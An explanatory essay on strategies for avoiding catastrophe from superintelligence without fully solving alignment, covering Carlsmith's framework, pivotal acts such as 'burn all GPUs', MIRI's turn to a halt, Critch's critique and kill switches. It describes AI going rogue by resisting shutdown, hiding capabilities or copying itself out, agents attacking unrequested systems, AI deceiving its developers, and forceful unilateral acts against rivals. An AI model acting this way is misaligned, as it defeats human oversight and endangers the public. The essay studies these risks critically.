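# Pivotal acts and other ways to avoid catastrophe from superintelligence without fully solving alignment

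## What it means to avoid catastrophe without solving alignment

Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built it yet. Many researchers fear that a superintelligent AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend could take control of the future away from humans. Most plans for preventing this start with solving the alignment problem, which means learning how to make a superintelligent AI reliably do what people want. This may turn out to be very hard, or it may just take so long that someone builds superintelligence first.

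Other plans could succeed, by their own standards, without anyone fully solving alignment. Some would have a limited AI carry out one decisive task. Others would have governments halt or slow development, or would rely on threats between states or a balance of power. Judging these plans requires an account of what counts as success. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers one in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, which distinguishes several kinds of success.

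### Superintelligence, alignment and loss of control

Carlsmith counts an AI as superintelligent if it is vastly better than any human expert at basically every cognitive task where that is possible. This excludes tasks like tic-tac-toe, where nobody can be vastly better than a competent human. A "minimal superintelligence", which only just meets this definition, might be much weaker than the most powerful AI that is scientifically possible, so people who can manage the weaker system cannot assume that they could manage the stronger one.

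Alignment means making an AI system reliably try to do what its developers or users intend. An aligned system can still be incompetent. Weakness or good confinement can also make a misaligned system harmless. Carlsmith therefore defines a solution by whether people can safely get the system's best work out of it, rather than by the system's motives. He leaves open how much of the safety comes from those motives and how much from limits on its options.

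Loss of control is an outcome in which AI systems acting against human intentions end up holding most power. An AI has "gone rogue", in Carlsmith's phrase, when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, hiding what it can do, or copying itself out of the place where it is supposed to run. If enough of this happens and nobody manages to correct it, humans end up sidelined or dead. No single AI has to plan the result. Many systems with different aims could fight and trade among themselves while people lost power, much as humans came to dominate the planet without any one group organising it.

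The definition of loss of control is narrower than "AI goes badly". It excludes cases where people freely hand power to AI systems, however foolish that may be, and cases where an AI general obeys a dictator's order to invade a neighbour. The second case starts to become loss of control if the dictator asks for the army back and the general refuses. A world can therefore avoid loss of control and still be terrible, which matters for any plan that works by giving one group a great deal of power.

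### How near it is

Estimates of how close superintelligence is changed sharply in the autumn of 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged it likely that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would arrive during 2027. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That milestone falls somewhat short of being "vastly better" than those experts, and their forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development much. The largest factor in their revision was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the developer Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate.

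Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but denies that this implies much about other fields. Getting from a superhuman AI researcher to a system that excels in every field may depend on data from outside AI research, which could be slow to collect, and METR did not study that step. This objection is fair, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress. One of those leaders, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes AI as passing human abilities "in domain after domain" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Superintelligence within a few years is therefore a serious possibility,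 but far from settled.

### Two goals, and the outcomes between them

Carlsmith starts from two goals, Safety and Benefits. Safety, in his restricted sense, means avoiding loss of control. Benefits means gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, which might include cured diseases, an end to poverty and much faster science. The alignment problem exists because these goals conflict. People who cared only about Safety could decline to build superintelligence, but pursuing Benefits puts Safety at risk.

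In this definition, "access" means that some humans could have the benefits if they chose to. A society that could cure cancer with its AI but never does has still achieved Benefits. An uncomfortable consequence is that a totalitarian regime that uses its AI mostly for bad ends has too. "Main" means that a rough equivalent of the benefits is enough, even if it is slower or more expensive.

The allowance for rough equivalents matters a good deal, because there may be ways to get most of what superintelligence offers without building the kind of system that people fear. The feared kind is an agent: a system that makes and carries out coherent plans, at least partly for fairly long-term ends, using a sophisticated model of the world. Carlsmith lists several substitutes:

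- AI that is not an agent at all, or agents whose abilities are narrow or uneven;
- agents that run very fast but think only somewhat better than humans;
- agents that care only about short-term results, or that do not choose their actions by the consequences;
- enhanced human thinking, by way of brain-computer interfaces, biological changes, or detailed emulations of human brains on computers.

How much the world would lose by using fast, slightly superhuman AIs instead of a superintelligence depends on what slows progress. If a cancer cure requires years of experiments on real patients, a superintelligence may not find it much sooner than a large staff of these AIs would, though Carlsmith grants that it might, by learning more from limited data.

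He derives three outcomes from the two goals. Failure is losing Safety, whatever else happens. "Costly non-failure" is Safety without Benefits. Victory is achieving both, but it means solving only this one problem, since the totalitarian regime could achieve it too. He hopes for victory but thinks people should accept costly non-failure if they must.

He then divides the ways of not failing into three groups. People *avoid* the alignment problem if they never build superintelligent agents. They *handle* it if they build such agents and stay safe but cannot safely use the agents' main abilities, so the agents do only a few kinds of task or work under extreme restrictions. They *solve* it if they build the agents, stay safe, and become able to use those main abilities safely. Combining the two classifications gives six categories, one of which is empty.

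| | Costly non-failure | Victory |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding** | A ban on superintelligence holds, and nothing takes its place | Narrow AI, non-agentic AI or people with enhanced minds supply most of the benefits |
| **Handling** | Superintelligent agents do mathematics in a sealed facility, and the world goes without the rest | The same agents do mathematics, while safer and weaker AIs run the work in medicine and engineering |
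| **Solving** | Empty, because solving includes access to the benefits | Superintelligent agents work as honest, capable assistants on almost anything people ask |

The table does not include failure, which can happen in very different ways. At one extreme, a single AI escapes from a secure laboratory that was only testing it. At the other, AI systems stop obeying people who have already let them run companies, courts and armies.

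Carlsmith concentrates on solving alignment because people may well build superintelligent agents quite soon, even if avoiding them would have been wiser, and he thinks somebody should prepare for that. He admits that this focus risks neglecting the other two rows. Most of the plans that require less than alignment are in those rows.

### Whether avoidance can last

By these definitions, the world is avoiding the alignment problem today, because no superintelligent agents exist and no AI has taken control. This is a costly non-failure, because nobody has the main benefits of superintelligence by any other means. Carlsmith adds "though perhaps, not for much longer", and asks whether a strategy of Safety without Benefits is sustainable.

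The world has avoided superintelligence so far mainly because nobody knew how to build it, which is almost no evidence about whether people will hold back once they can. Either people keep superintelligent agents from ever existing, or they eventually build them and then solve the alignment problem, handle it without solving it, or fail.

Avoidance could also make people less safe in the long run, if staying safe requires help from superintelligence. Among the benefits of superintelligence, Carlsmith singles out "transition benefits", meaning help with the transition to a world of advanced AI. A well-directed superintelligence could design the next generation of systems safely, or warn that it could not. It could also help contain risks from reckless developers, help governments coordinate, and advise on decisions that are both ethically and technically hard.

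How much this weakens the case for avoidance depends on how capable the AI helper has to be. Carlsmith thinks that AIs well short of superintelligence, perhaps close to human level and much better at some tasks than others, might radically improve the situation, and he calls them a key source of hope. If he is right, a world could go without superintelligence and still have much of the help it needs. But if only a full superintelligence could provide that help, avoidance looks more like a delay, valuable mainly for what people do with the extra time.

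### The problem of the second project

Suppose that one company builds a superintelligence with great care and nothing goes wrong, while its less careful rivals are a few months behind. The company's success does not make its rivals' systems safe. Carlsmith says explicitly that an actor can solve the alignment problem, in his sense, and still be too late. A rogue AI may already be loose, the careful actor may hold too small a share of the world's power compared with the incautious ones, or its methods may be too slow to keep up in an ongoing race.

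When many projects each carry an independent risk of catastrophe, making one of them safe reduces the total risk only slightly. If ten projects reach superintelligence, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a loss of control that is catastrophic and irreversible for everyone, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>). If one project became perfectly safe, the chance would fall only to about 37 per cent. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds for similar ones.

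Refusing to build does no better, since the other nine projects would continue. Some leading developers now make a similar argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes steps that begin with his own company, then extend to other companies in democratic countries and finally to coordination among governments worldwide. He cites an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks every frontier company should act as if this had happened to it, and he reports similar but less severe incidents elsewhere, including at Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, also calls for international coordination.

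The weakest assumption in the toy calculation is independence, because whoever gets there first can change the odds for everyone who follows. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Carlsmith points out that almost every developer has its own reasons to fear losing control, so better information about the danger, or safety methods that are easy to adopt, might persuade a reckless one to be more careful. He makes an exception for anyone who simply wants the most powerful system possible and does not care what it values. How much this helps depends on whether defence can keep up with attack and whether the careful project is far enough ahead for its help to arrive in time, and neither is guaranteed. Still, the calculation shows that a plan must make the safety of later projects depend on something other than their own care.

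### How safe, and for how long

Carlsmith considers several stricter standards but doesn't require them. One of them, *safety at all scales*, would mean being able to scale safely to the most powerful AI agents that could ever exist. He thinks it makes no sense for humans to try to work all of that out now, and that it would be better to get a minimal superintelligence working safely and have it do the research. It might not find a safe way to go further, which would be bad news, but humans working alone would be very unlikely to find one either.

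*Permanent safety* would mean a world secure against loss of control forever, whether because people know how to build more powerful systems safely or because nobody is building them. Carlsmith's objection to seeking this is partly one of temperament. He thinks it would "grip too hard" and try to control too much of the future, when a generation's proper task is to leave its successors well placed to do their part. Nor does he require safety for the first few decades, or safety methods efficient enough to keep up with the most reckless competitor. He says these things matter but concern what people do with an aligned superintelligence, which he prefers to keep separate from the technical problem of aligning one.

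Carlsmith can leave the later dangers to a safe superintelligent adviser, which is a reasonable division of labour for someone who wants to solve alignment. Someone who defends a ban as a way to avoid the problem has no such adviser, and must show either that the ban will last or that the extra time will put people in a better position when it ends. But the defender can draw on Carlsmith's remarks on permanence, which suggest that a thirty-year halt would not be a failure merely because it ended, if it left the world wiser and better prepared.

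Carlsmith also rejects the demand for *complete alignment*, in which a superintelligence fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. The demand comes from an older argument that nothing can restrain a superintelligence and nobody can correct it once it is running, so it will push its goals to the extreme and ruin the future if they are even slightly wrong. Carlsmith takes none of these premises for granted. He thinks that limits on an AI's options and motives such as a refusal to lie may contribute to safety. He notes that even people who accept the older argument generally advise against aiming for perfect values at the start, and would begin with something more modest, such as an AI that accepts correction or one that carries out a particular task.

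### Six routes and three questions

Six proposals try to keep the world out of failure without waiting for a full solution:

- **A pivotal act:** one group uses a limited AI, which does a bounded task and little else, to take a single action that decisively improves humanity's prospects.
- **A pivotal process:** many actors bring about a change of the same size in many steps, with no one of them forcing it on the others.
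- **A halt:** governments stop the development of superintelligence, for a long time or for good.
- **A verified slowdown:** rival developers and states continue at an agreed pace, under checks that let each confirm that the others are complying.
- **Deterrence:** states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, so that nobody finds the attempt worth making.
- **A lasting balance:** many superintelligent systems exist side by side, and none of them, nor any group of them, becomes strong enough to overpower the rest.

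People who favour different routes mostly disagree about three questions:

- Could an AI limited enough to be trusted do enough to protect the world from the projects that come after it?
- How much time, money and performance does a safe system cost compared with a careless one, a difference known as the alignment tax?
- Would rivals who distrust each other reach an agreement, and would it last once one of them saw an advantage in breaking it?

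## The case for a pivotal act

If a careful project cannot get its rivals to be careful, it might use a pivotal act to prevent their carelessness from causing a catastrophe. Humanity could then work on the harder problems without a deadline. The idea comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and especially from its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and his colleagues doubt that anyone is on course to manage such an act, and since 2023 MIRI has campaigned for a worldwide halt instead. Their argument still matters because it sets out what a plan has to achieve if several groups can each end the world.

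### What counts as pivotal

The standard definition comes from *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky used for reference articles about alignment. It defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". In practice, this means an action that ensures a good outcome or makes one far more likely.

"Pivotal" used to also cover events that ruin the future, so an AI that killed everyone would have caused a pivotal event. This made it hard to discuss how difficult pivotal acts are, since destroying the world is probably much easier than saving it. In November 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI, with Yudkowsky's agreement, edited the entry to match how researchers already used the term. "Pivotal act" now refers only to good acts, and events that ruin the future are called "existential catastrophes."

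Arbital calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that people should not stretch its definition. Suppose a funder offers grants to prevent AI from wiping out humanity, and an applicant would rather write a paper on unemployment among lorry drivers, which she knows she can finish. She could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostile countries are more likely to start an AI arms race. Even if each step is true, her paper would be only one of thousands of small influences on whether AI wipes out humanity, and the same reasoning would justify almost any research.

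Two imaginary machines from the entry illustrate what counts as a pivotal act. The first is an AI confined so tightly that it can only produce proofs of theorems its owners chose in advance. A computer checks each proof and discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This could do a lot for mathematics, which helps alignment research, but it isn't a pivotal act because nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would make the world safe. The second machine scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. The researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail. But building this machine counts as a pivotal act because each researcher would get about 27 years of thinking out of one ordinary day, instead of racing the rest of the world at equal speed.

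The entry's other candidates include making some people much smarter than anyone now alive and using a limited AI to prevent hostile superintelligences from arising. It excludes curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market and proving the Riemann hypothesis. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck. Red aces are good superintelligences, black aces are fatal ones, and the many other cards are lesser AI systems. Dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card stops it. A company that sells voice assistants has dealt an ordinary card that doesn't stop the dealing, so someone else can still deal an ace later.

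| What a card does | How the entry classes it |
|---|---|
| Raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% | Pivotal |
| Stops anyone from ever drawing an ace | Hugely significant, though not necessarily good |
| Raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% | Highly desirable, but not pivotal |
| Makes the dealing 1% slower or faster | Not significant on this scale |
| Adds or removes an ordinary card | Not significant on this scale |

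The exclusion of the 51% card is the hardest to accept. If a black ace kills everyone, improving the odds by one percentage point saves about 80 million lives in expectation. The entry excludes the card because the game and its best strategy stay the same afterwards. This is a sensible rule for where to search for large effects, but it does not rule out small improvements adding up to a plan. Eighty one-point cards would do as much as the card that moves the share from 10% to 90%, if people could find that many and their effects accumulated. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who prefers a process shared among many institutions, is more hopeful about that than MIRI is.

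### The argument, premise by premise

Yudkowsky gave a compact version of the argument in September 2021, in a written debate with Richard Ngo, a researcher who worked on AI governance. The transcripts of Ngo and Yudkowsky are one of the two main texts, and the other is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect disaster. Both use the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, for AI with at least the breadth of human ability. The argument runs roughly as follows:

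1. Unaligned superintelligence kills everyone by default.
2. Soon after one group can build it, several others can too.
3. Persuasion and ordinary regulation will not stop all of them.
4. An AI fit for one bounded task is easier to align than one that runs the future.
5. So the first capable group should use such an AI to end the danger, and spend the time it gains on the remaining problems.

MIRI (2024) compares humanity's default fate to that of crabgrass on the site of a planned car park, which the builders destroy without malice because they have other uses for the ground. *AGI Ruin* adds that people must get the first dangerous system right, because nobody would survive a fatal mistake to learn from it. Yudkowsky's standard for getting it right is low, however. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people.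 Meeting that standard is nearer to what Carlsmith calls handling the alignment problem than to solving it.

Such a low standard makes sense only if the alternative is almost certain death. An act that carries a 40 per cent risk of its own is a great improvement to someone who puts the danger without it at 95 per cent, but much worse than doing nothing to someone who puts that danger at 10 per cent. If unaligned superintelligence is usually survivable, a group that forcibly stopped everyone else would probably be the greater danger.

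The deadline for a pivotal act depends on how many groups can build AGI. In the debate, Yudkowsky described a best case in which only a few actors have AGI for between three months and two years, and can agree among themselves not to push it to a lethal level. *AGI Ruin* says that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. A leader who only avoids causing a catastrophe itself therefore protects nobody for long. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is safe, but building one does not prevent Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

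These intervals are his estimates, and he does not derive them. The argument needs a lead of intermediate length. A project that could stay ten years ahead could spend those years on safety and would have little reason to act against anyone, while a project only a few weeks ahead might have no time to act at all.

*AGI Ruin* argues that if governments got all the powerful actors to hold back together, this would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. In a conversation with Yudkowsky published in February 2022, Ngo raised nuclear weapons as a precedent. They discuss how a pessimist in the 1930s might have predicted that people would be building nuclear bombs in their back gardens within thirty years of the first one, and how that prediction would have been hard to refute.

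Yudkowsky agreed that nuclear weapons had gone surprisingly well, but thought they had advantages that AI lacks. Not every country can mine uranium, and centrifuges were hard to build. AI also earns its owner more money as it gets more powerful, up to a fatal threshold that nobody knows how to locate, whereas a bomb does not. Software improves too, and Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that algorithmic progress had increased efficiency 44-fold over seven years. At that rate, governments that started by policing clusters of 44,000 chips would have to police clusters of 1,000 seven years later. Yudkowsky accepted that great powers could hold out against such progress for seven years if AI resembled nuclear weapons in the other respects, and he saw some promise in the narrow global supply chain for chips.

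Another participant, Carl Shulman, pointed out that the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons included verification and worked. He said the biological weapons treaty had none because the powers did not care much about those weapons. His examples are evidence against the general claim that states cannot restrain themselves, but they don't settle whether inspectors could check software as well as they check centrifuges. If ordinary politics can stop every project, nobody needs to use a superhuman AI to stop them.

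The premise about bounded tasks rests on a comparison in *AGI Ruin* between two kinds of AI that people might try to build. A "Sovereign" would want exactly what humanity would want after reflection, so people could safely let it run the future with no way to stop it. A corrigible AI would have imperfect goals but accept correction. Yudkowsky thinks that people would fail at both on a first attempt, but that the corrigible AI is less hopeless. MIRI (2017) had given a simpler reason for keeping the task small, which is that each additional capability makes alignment substantially harder.

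In his debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he expected the first usable alignment method, if one ever arrived, to be about 98 per cent keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous subjects it didn't need to consider. The other 2 per cent would be getting it to think about the one dangerous subject it did need, without devising a way to kill people. He considered designing tiny machines lethally dangerous, but less so than writing AI code or modelling human psychology in detail. He therefore rejected Ngo's suggestion that the pivotal act might be an AI making a breakthrough in alignment research, which he thought would involve both of the more dangerous subjects.

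Ngo replied that AIs would probably become strongly superhuman at research before they became strongly superhuman at seeking power. He argued that evolution rewarded humans for gaining power over others, and that training a network on mathematics or science does this much less. Yudkowsky answered that abilities can't be separated so neatly, just as nobody can build a system that drives red cars very well but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones. This is a serious reply, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's own plan, because a group gains less by asking for only one task if abilities are closely linked. Yudkowsky accepts this. In *AGI Ruin* he compares an AI carrying out a pivotal act to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the design that keeps it from melting down. He also denies that any AI weak enough to be harmless could do the job, though that claim depends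 on particular proposals.

If a bounded AI is no easier to align than a Sovereign, the first group has to either solve the whole alignment problem under time pressure or not build the AI. A bounded AI could also be easier to align but still too hard, which is closer to what MIRI came to believe.

### The premise that carries most weight

Someone can accept that superintelligence is deadly and that many groups will soon be able to build it, and still conclude that governments should ban it. The case for one group to act on everyone's behalf also requires the premise that persuasion and regulation will fail. Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time and moderated the debate, thought the two sides disagreed mainly about whether general ability quickly makes an AI dangerous and about how easily people could end the danger with politics or with unthreatening AI. He suspected that progress on the second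 question would have to wait until Ngo had thought more about governance strategies.

It is also the premise with the least support, because neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky showed what governments would do. In the first conversation Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default". The idea starts from a world that is lost unless somebody does something drastic, and it takes little account of how institutions might respond as AI improves. Ngo expected useful but limited AI to create great wealth and make people take the danger much more seriously. Yudkowsky offered to discuss the objection, but they decided to keep to one line of argument. In the later conversation they returned to politics mostly through the comparison with nuclear weapons, and Ngo ended by saying that he still had to come up with concrete governance plans he was excited about.

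In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo summarised the position as requiring three things of whoever builds AGI first: they must align it to some extent, decide not to scale it beyond the point where their alignment methods fail, and carry out an act that prevents others from doing so. Yudkowsky corrected one detail. He said that alignment methods are very far from adequate on the current course, but he would not say that they *will* be inadequate, since that would be "declaring for lying down and dying".

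### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky argues that the first capable group must do something drastic. When asked what, he usually answers "burn all GPUs", or in the 2021 debate "melt all GPUs". GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the main chips for training and running AI. In the full version, an AI designs microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air, destroy the world's GPUs and do nothing else.

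He does not recommend this. The machines would have to handle all the complications of the outside world, so getting them to do only what their makers intended would take far more alignment work than a sensible group would choose to take on. *AGI Ruin* calls the example a "mild overestimate" of the power required. He can disown the example only if it is an overestimate, because if no easier act would work, burning the GPUs would be the right answer.

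He chose an alarming example for several reasons. He thinks every act strong enough to work lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can respectably discuss, so a mild example would understate both the power involved and the outrage it would cause. Naming a real candidate would start an argument about that candidate. If someone is outraged by a stand-in, he can truthfully reply that he does not plan to do it. In 2021 he said he had a different act in mind, one that would be easier to align an AI to perform but equally unacceptable politically, and he did not say what it was.

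Yudkowsky also uses the example to test alignment proposals, by asking how someone could use a proposed method to align a system able to shut down all the GPUs in the world. He says many proposals fail at once because the system they describe either could not do anything so powerful or would not be easy to align if it could. One case he gives is setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically literate arguments. That might improve public debate, but a rival laboratory could still continue building its own system.

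The example conveys scale well but is less useful as evidence that a suitable act exists. Yudkowsky rejects the act he describes and does not disclose the one he prefers, so nobody else can judge whether the preferred act is easier or whether people could tolerate it. The example also leaves out what happens after the chips are burned. Burning them once would gain only the time that factories need to replace them. For the effect to last, the machines would have to stay and burn the replacements, or the group would need a plan it could finish before the replacements arrived.

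### How MIRI came to campaign for a halt

MIRI has changed its mind before. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

In December 2017 MIRI published a strategy that included a pivotal act, though it didn't use the term. MIRI reasoned backwards from the future it wanted. Humanity would need a stable period to work out what a good future is. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", during which AGI could cause a catastrophe within decades. Ending it would take some new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely source was an AGI that could safely automate a small set of engineering tasks. Somebody would therefore have to build a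 "minimal aligned AGI". Bensinger explained that this meant an AGI with the fewest possible capabilities, built with the greatest possible care, after some readers took it to mean minimal effort on alignment.

The builder would need tight security, trustworthy leadership, a detailed understanding of how the system solved each part of a problem, and a long enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI thought no existing project met all these conditions. Its own research was meant to help future developers choose designs they could align. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* states that MIRI was not trying to build the AGI itself.

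By December 2020, Soares was writing that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans and writing up its views. The debates with Ngo and *AGI Ruin* both date from this period. The best-known statements of the argument therefore come from people who had already lost confidence in their own way of making a pivotal act possible, and these statements are better read as an account of what survival would require than as a proposal.

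MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, published that January by chief executive Malo Bourgon, explains what changed next. "Until recently", MIRI had much more hope in a solution that relied on aligned AI than in an international ban, because the difficulties of a ban seemed so obvious. Then it became even less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, and some of its staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they had expected. The public and policymakers also took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum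 by asking attendees for their probability of doom.

MIRI then stated its goal more and more plainly. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI named public communication and policy change as its new top priority and hoped for agreements to stop frontier development "for a very long time". In May, Duleba (2024) wrote in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down that development worldwide, and that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. In a September briefing, MIRI found no "viable quick fixes or workarounds" to misaligned superintelligence. By December, MIRI (2024) was setting up several new teams to carry out the strategy, and it has since drafted a treaty.

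Lisa Thiergart, who also worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the January update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and that influencing decision-makers at the laboratories would achieve more than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

MIRI used to think a pivotal act was more likely to succeed than a halt. It now thinks the opposite, but considers both unlikely. The January update describes its policy efforts as "very unlikely to save us" and every other plan it knows of as even less likely to. Someone who shares MIRI's fears but has less confidence in governments, or more in limited AI, could still favor a pivotal act.

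The new plan keeps much of the older one. The halt would end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky and Soares would then use the time to enhance human intelligence, for instance by uploading people's minds to computers, and leave alignment to the resulting smarter people. Arbital had listed both enhancement and uploading as candidates for a pivotal act. The main difference is that governments would stop the dangerous projects by agreement, whereas the older plan relied on one group and its AI to stop them.

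## The case for a shared process instead of a single act

Andrew Critch shares many of Yudkowsky's fears. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully, and that if one group builds it safely, another will probably go on to build it unsafely. But he rejects the conclusion that the first group should use its AI to shut down the rest. His post *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) contains his objections, and *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), posted two months later, describes what he would prefer.

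Critch objects to pivotal acts that use force, by which he means violating, or threatening to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. An AI company might hack its rivals and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or run automated media campaigns to get them shut down by law. It might also show that it could do such things and demand that its rivals stop. Critch was answering an argument for such acts that he had heard from dozens of people, at least a dozen of whom were serious. His objections don't apply to every pivotal act, since Arbital's example of a machine that runs fifty researchers at high speed involves no force.

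### Harm before anyone acts

Critch thinks planning such an act does damage long before anyone can carry it out. The project has to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, which puts off institutions that might have worked with it. As the staff grows, its members no longer all know each other, and a new recruit who voices an ordinary doubt starts to look like someone who might betray the plan. The head of the company also worries that an employee who would sabotage a competitor for the greater good might slip out with a thumb drive and use an AI against the company. If the team gets a powerful tool, its members will feel pressure to use it before rivals can defend themselves.

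Rivals react too. Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies learn that a competitor is prepared to invade their property. They may fear for their physical safety, because an attack on hardware could go wrong and injure people. They also expect that whoever finishes first will control the future and choose which theory of safety to try, so they hurry and take more risks. This would undermine the plan, because it relies on a lead that rivals would be trying to shorten.

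These are predictions, and Critch names no company that was harmed by adopting such a plan. One reader replied that AI companies already have so many reasons to race that one more hardly matters. That is plausible for commercial rivals but less so for governments, since a government that ignores a foreign company's products might still respond to its plan to destroy computers on the government's territory.

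Another reader agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was a bad idea, but suggested a weaker norm that a decent group should perform one if it happens to become able to. Such a group would already know that regulation had failed to stop it and that others were probably close behind. The reader thought this norm would not intensify the race, since good people should be equally happy for any other good group to gain the ability first. But this requires rivals to agree about who is good, and Critch worries about racing because they don't.

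A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argued that once the company had an aligned AI, it wouldn't matter whether the company wanted to act alone, because the AI would talk it into doing so if that was best and out of it if that was a mistake. This argument doesn't help with harm done in the years before the AI exists. It also assumes an AI that people can trust for advice on strategy and politics, which Yudkowsky's bounded AI is not meant to give.

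### From danger to force

Critch is attacking the argument that the first group should destroy the other projects' hardware because AGI is dangerous and a careless second project is likely. He accepts both premises, though he would say "the world allows" the other projects to continue rather than "the group allows" it. The conclusion does not follow, because someone other than the first group could stop them.

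He expects a company to develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI. The company could show these to neutral, influential outsiders who had thought such abilities impossible or no cause for worry. The outsiders could then help regulate the technology, with advice from the industry, so no company would have to do all the work or make all the judgements alone at the last minute.

Critch is right about the argument as he states it, but MIRI's version also assumes that politics will fail, which fills most of the gap he points out. One reader made a similar point, writing that people who favour pivotal acts have not overlooked the United Nations but are much more pessimistic about convincing it, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". So Critch has found a disagreement about politics more than a fallacy.

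The pessimists' main evidence, from alignment researcher John Wentworth, is that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. Regulators have ideas for a ban, and scientists have already shown how frightening the results can be. Wentworth thinks this research should be easier to stop than dangerous AI, because everyone knows what a plague looks like and nobody makes a fortune from the experiments, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice. He asked how a demonstration would lead governments to stop dangerous AI when demonstrations have not led them to stop gain-of-function research.

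Another commenter suggested that AI differs from gain-of-function research, which threatens individual people more than governments. An AI that was demonstrably able to overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, and states tend to protect themselves. This is a real difference, but it only helps if the company can give the demonstration safely and officials understand what they have seen.

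Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the drawbacks of aiming for a unilateral act without comparing them with the difficulty of the alternative. He thought a group aiming to act alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than one aiming to get the major governments to act together, even after allowing for everyone else's reaction. Critch answered that Wentworth was still ignoring what would lead up to the act, since nobody could build a project capable of it without causing fear and panic on the way. Neither offered an estimate that would settle the disagreement. Wentworth's orders of magnitude are a guess, but he is right that listing the drawbacks of one route doesn't show that the other is better.

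### Who should be able to switch AI off

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware quickly in an emergency, for example when an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is developing one unsafely. His example is a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, which would do much less collateral damage than bombing. He calls developing such tools Idea A, for "Alright". Idea B, for "Bad", is that AI developers should be the ones planning to build them. A developer that uses its own AGI to plan or carry out the attack also has to trust an AI that may be deceiving it.

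Yudkowsky replied that Idea A sounded "obviously impossible in real life", and told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since that should be far simpler. Critch admitted that if he were betting from outside the universe, he might take Yudkowsky's side, but he did not think it productive to give up on getting mainstream institutions to cooperate. He believes people should work on the shared route because their efforts improve the odds, though he does not predict that they will succeed.

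By the autumn of 2026, the emergency stop, or "kill switch", had become an ordinary political topic. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares it with the systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when instruments detect danger. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for one. Several American lawmakers want one, but *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it dangerously unclear who would use it, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified.

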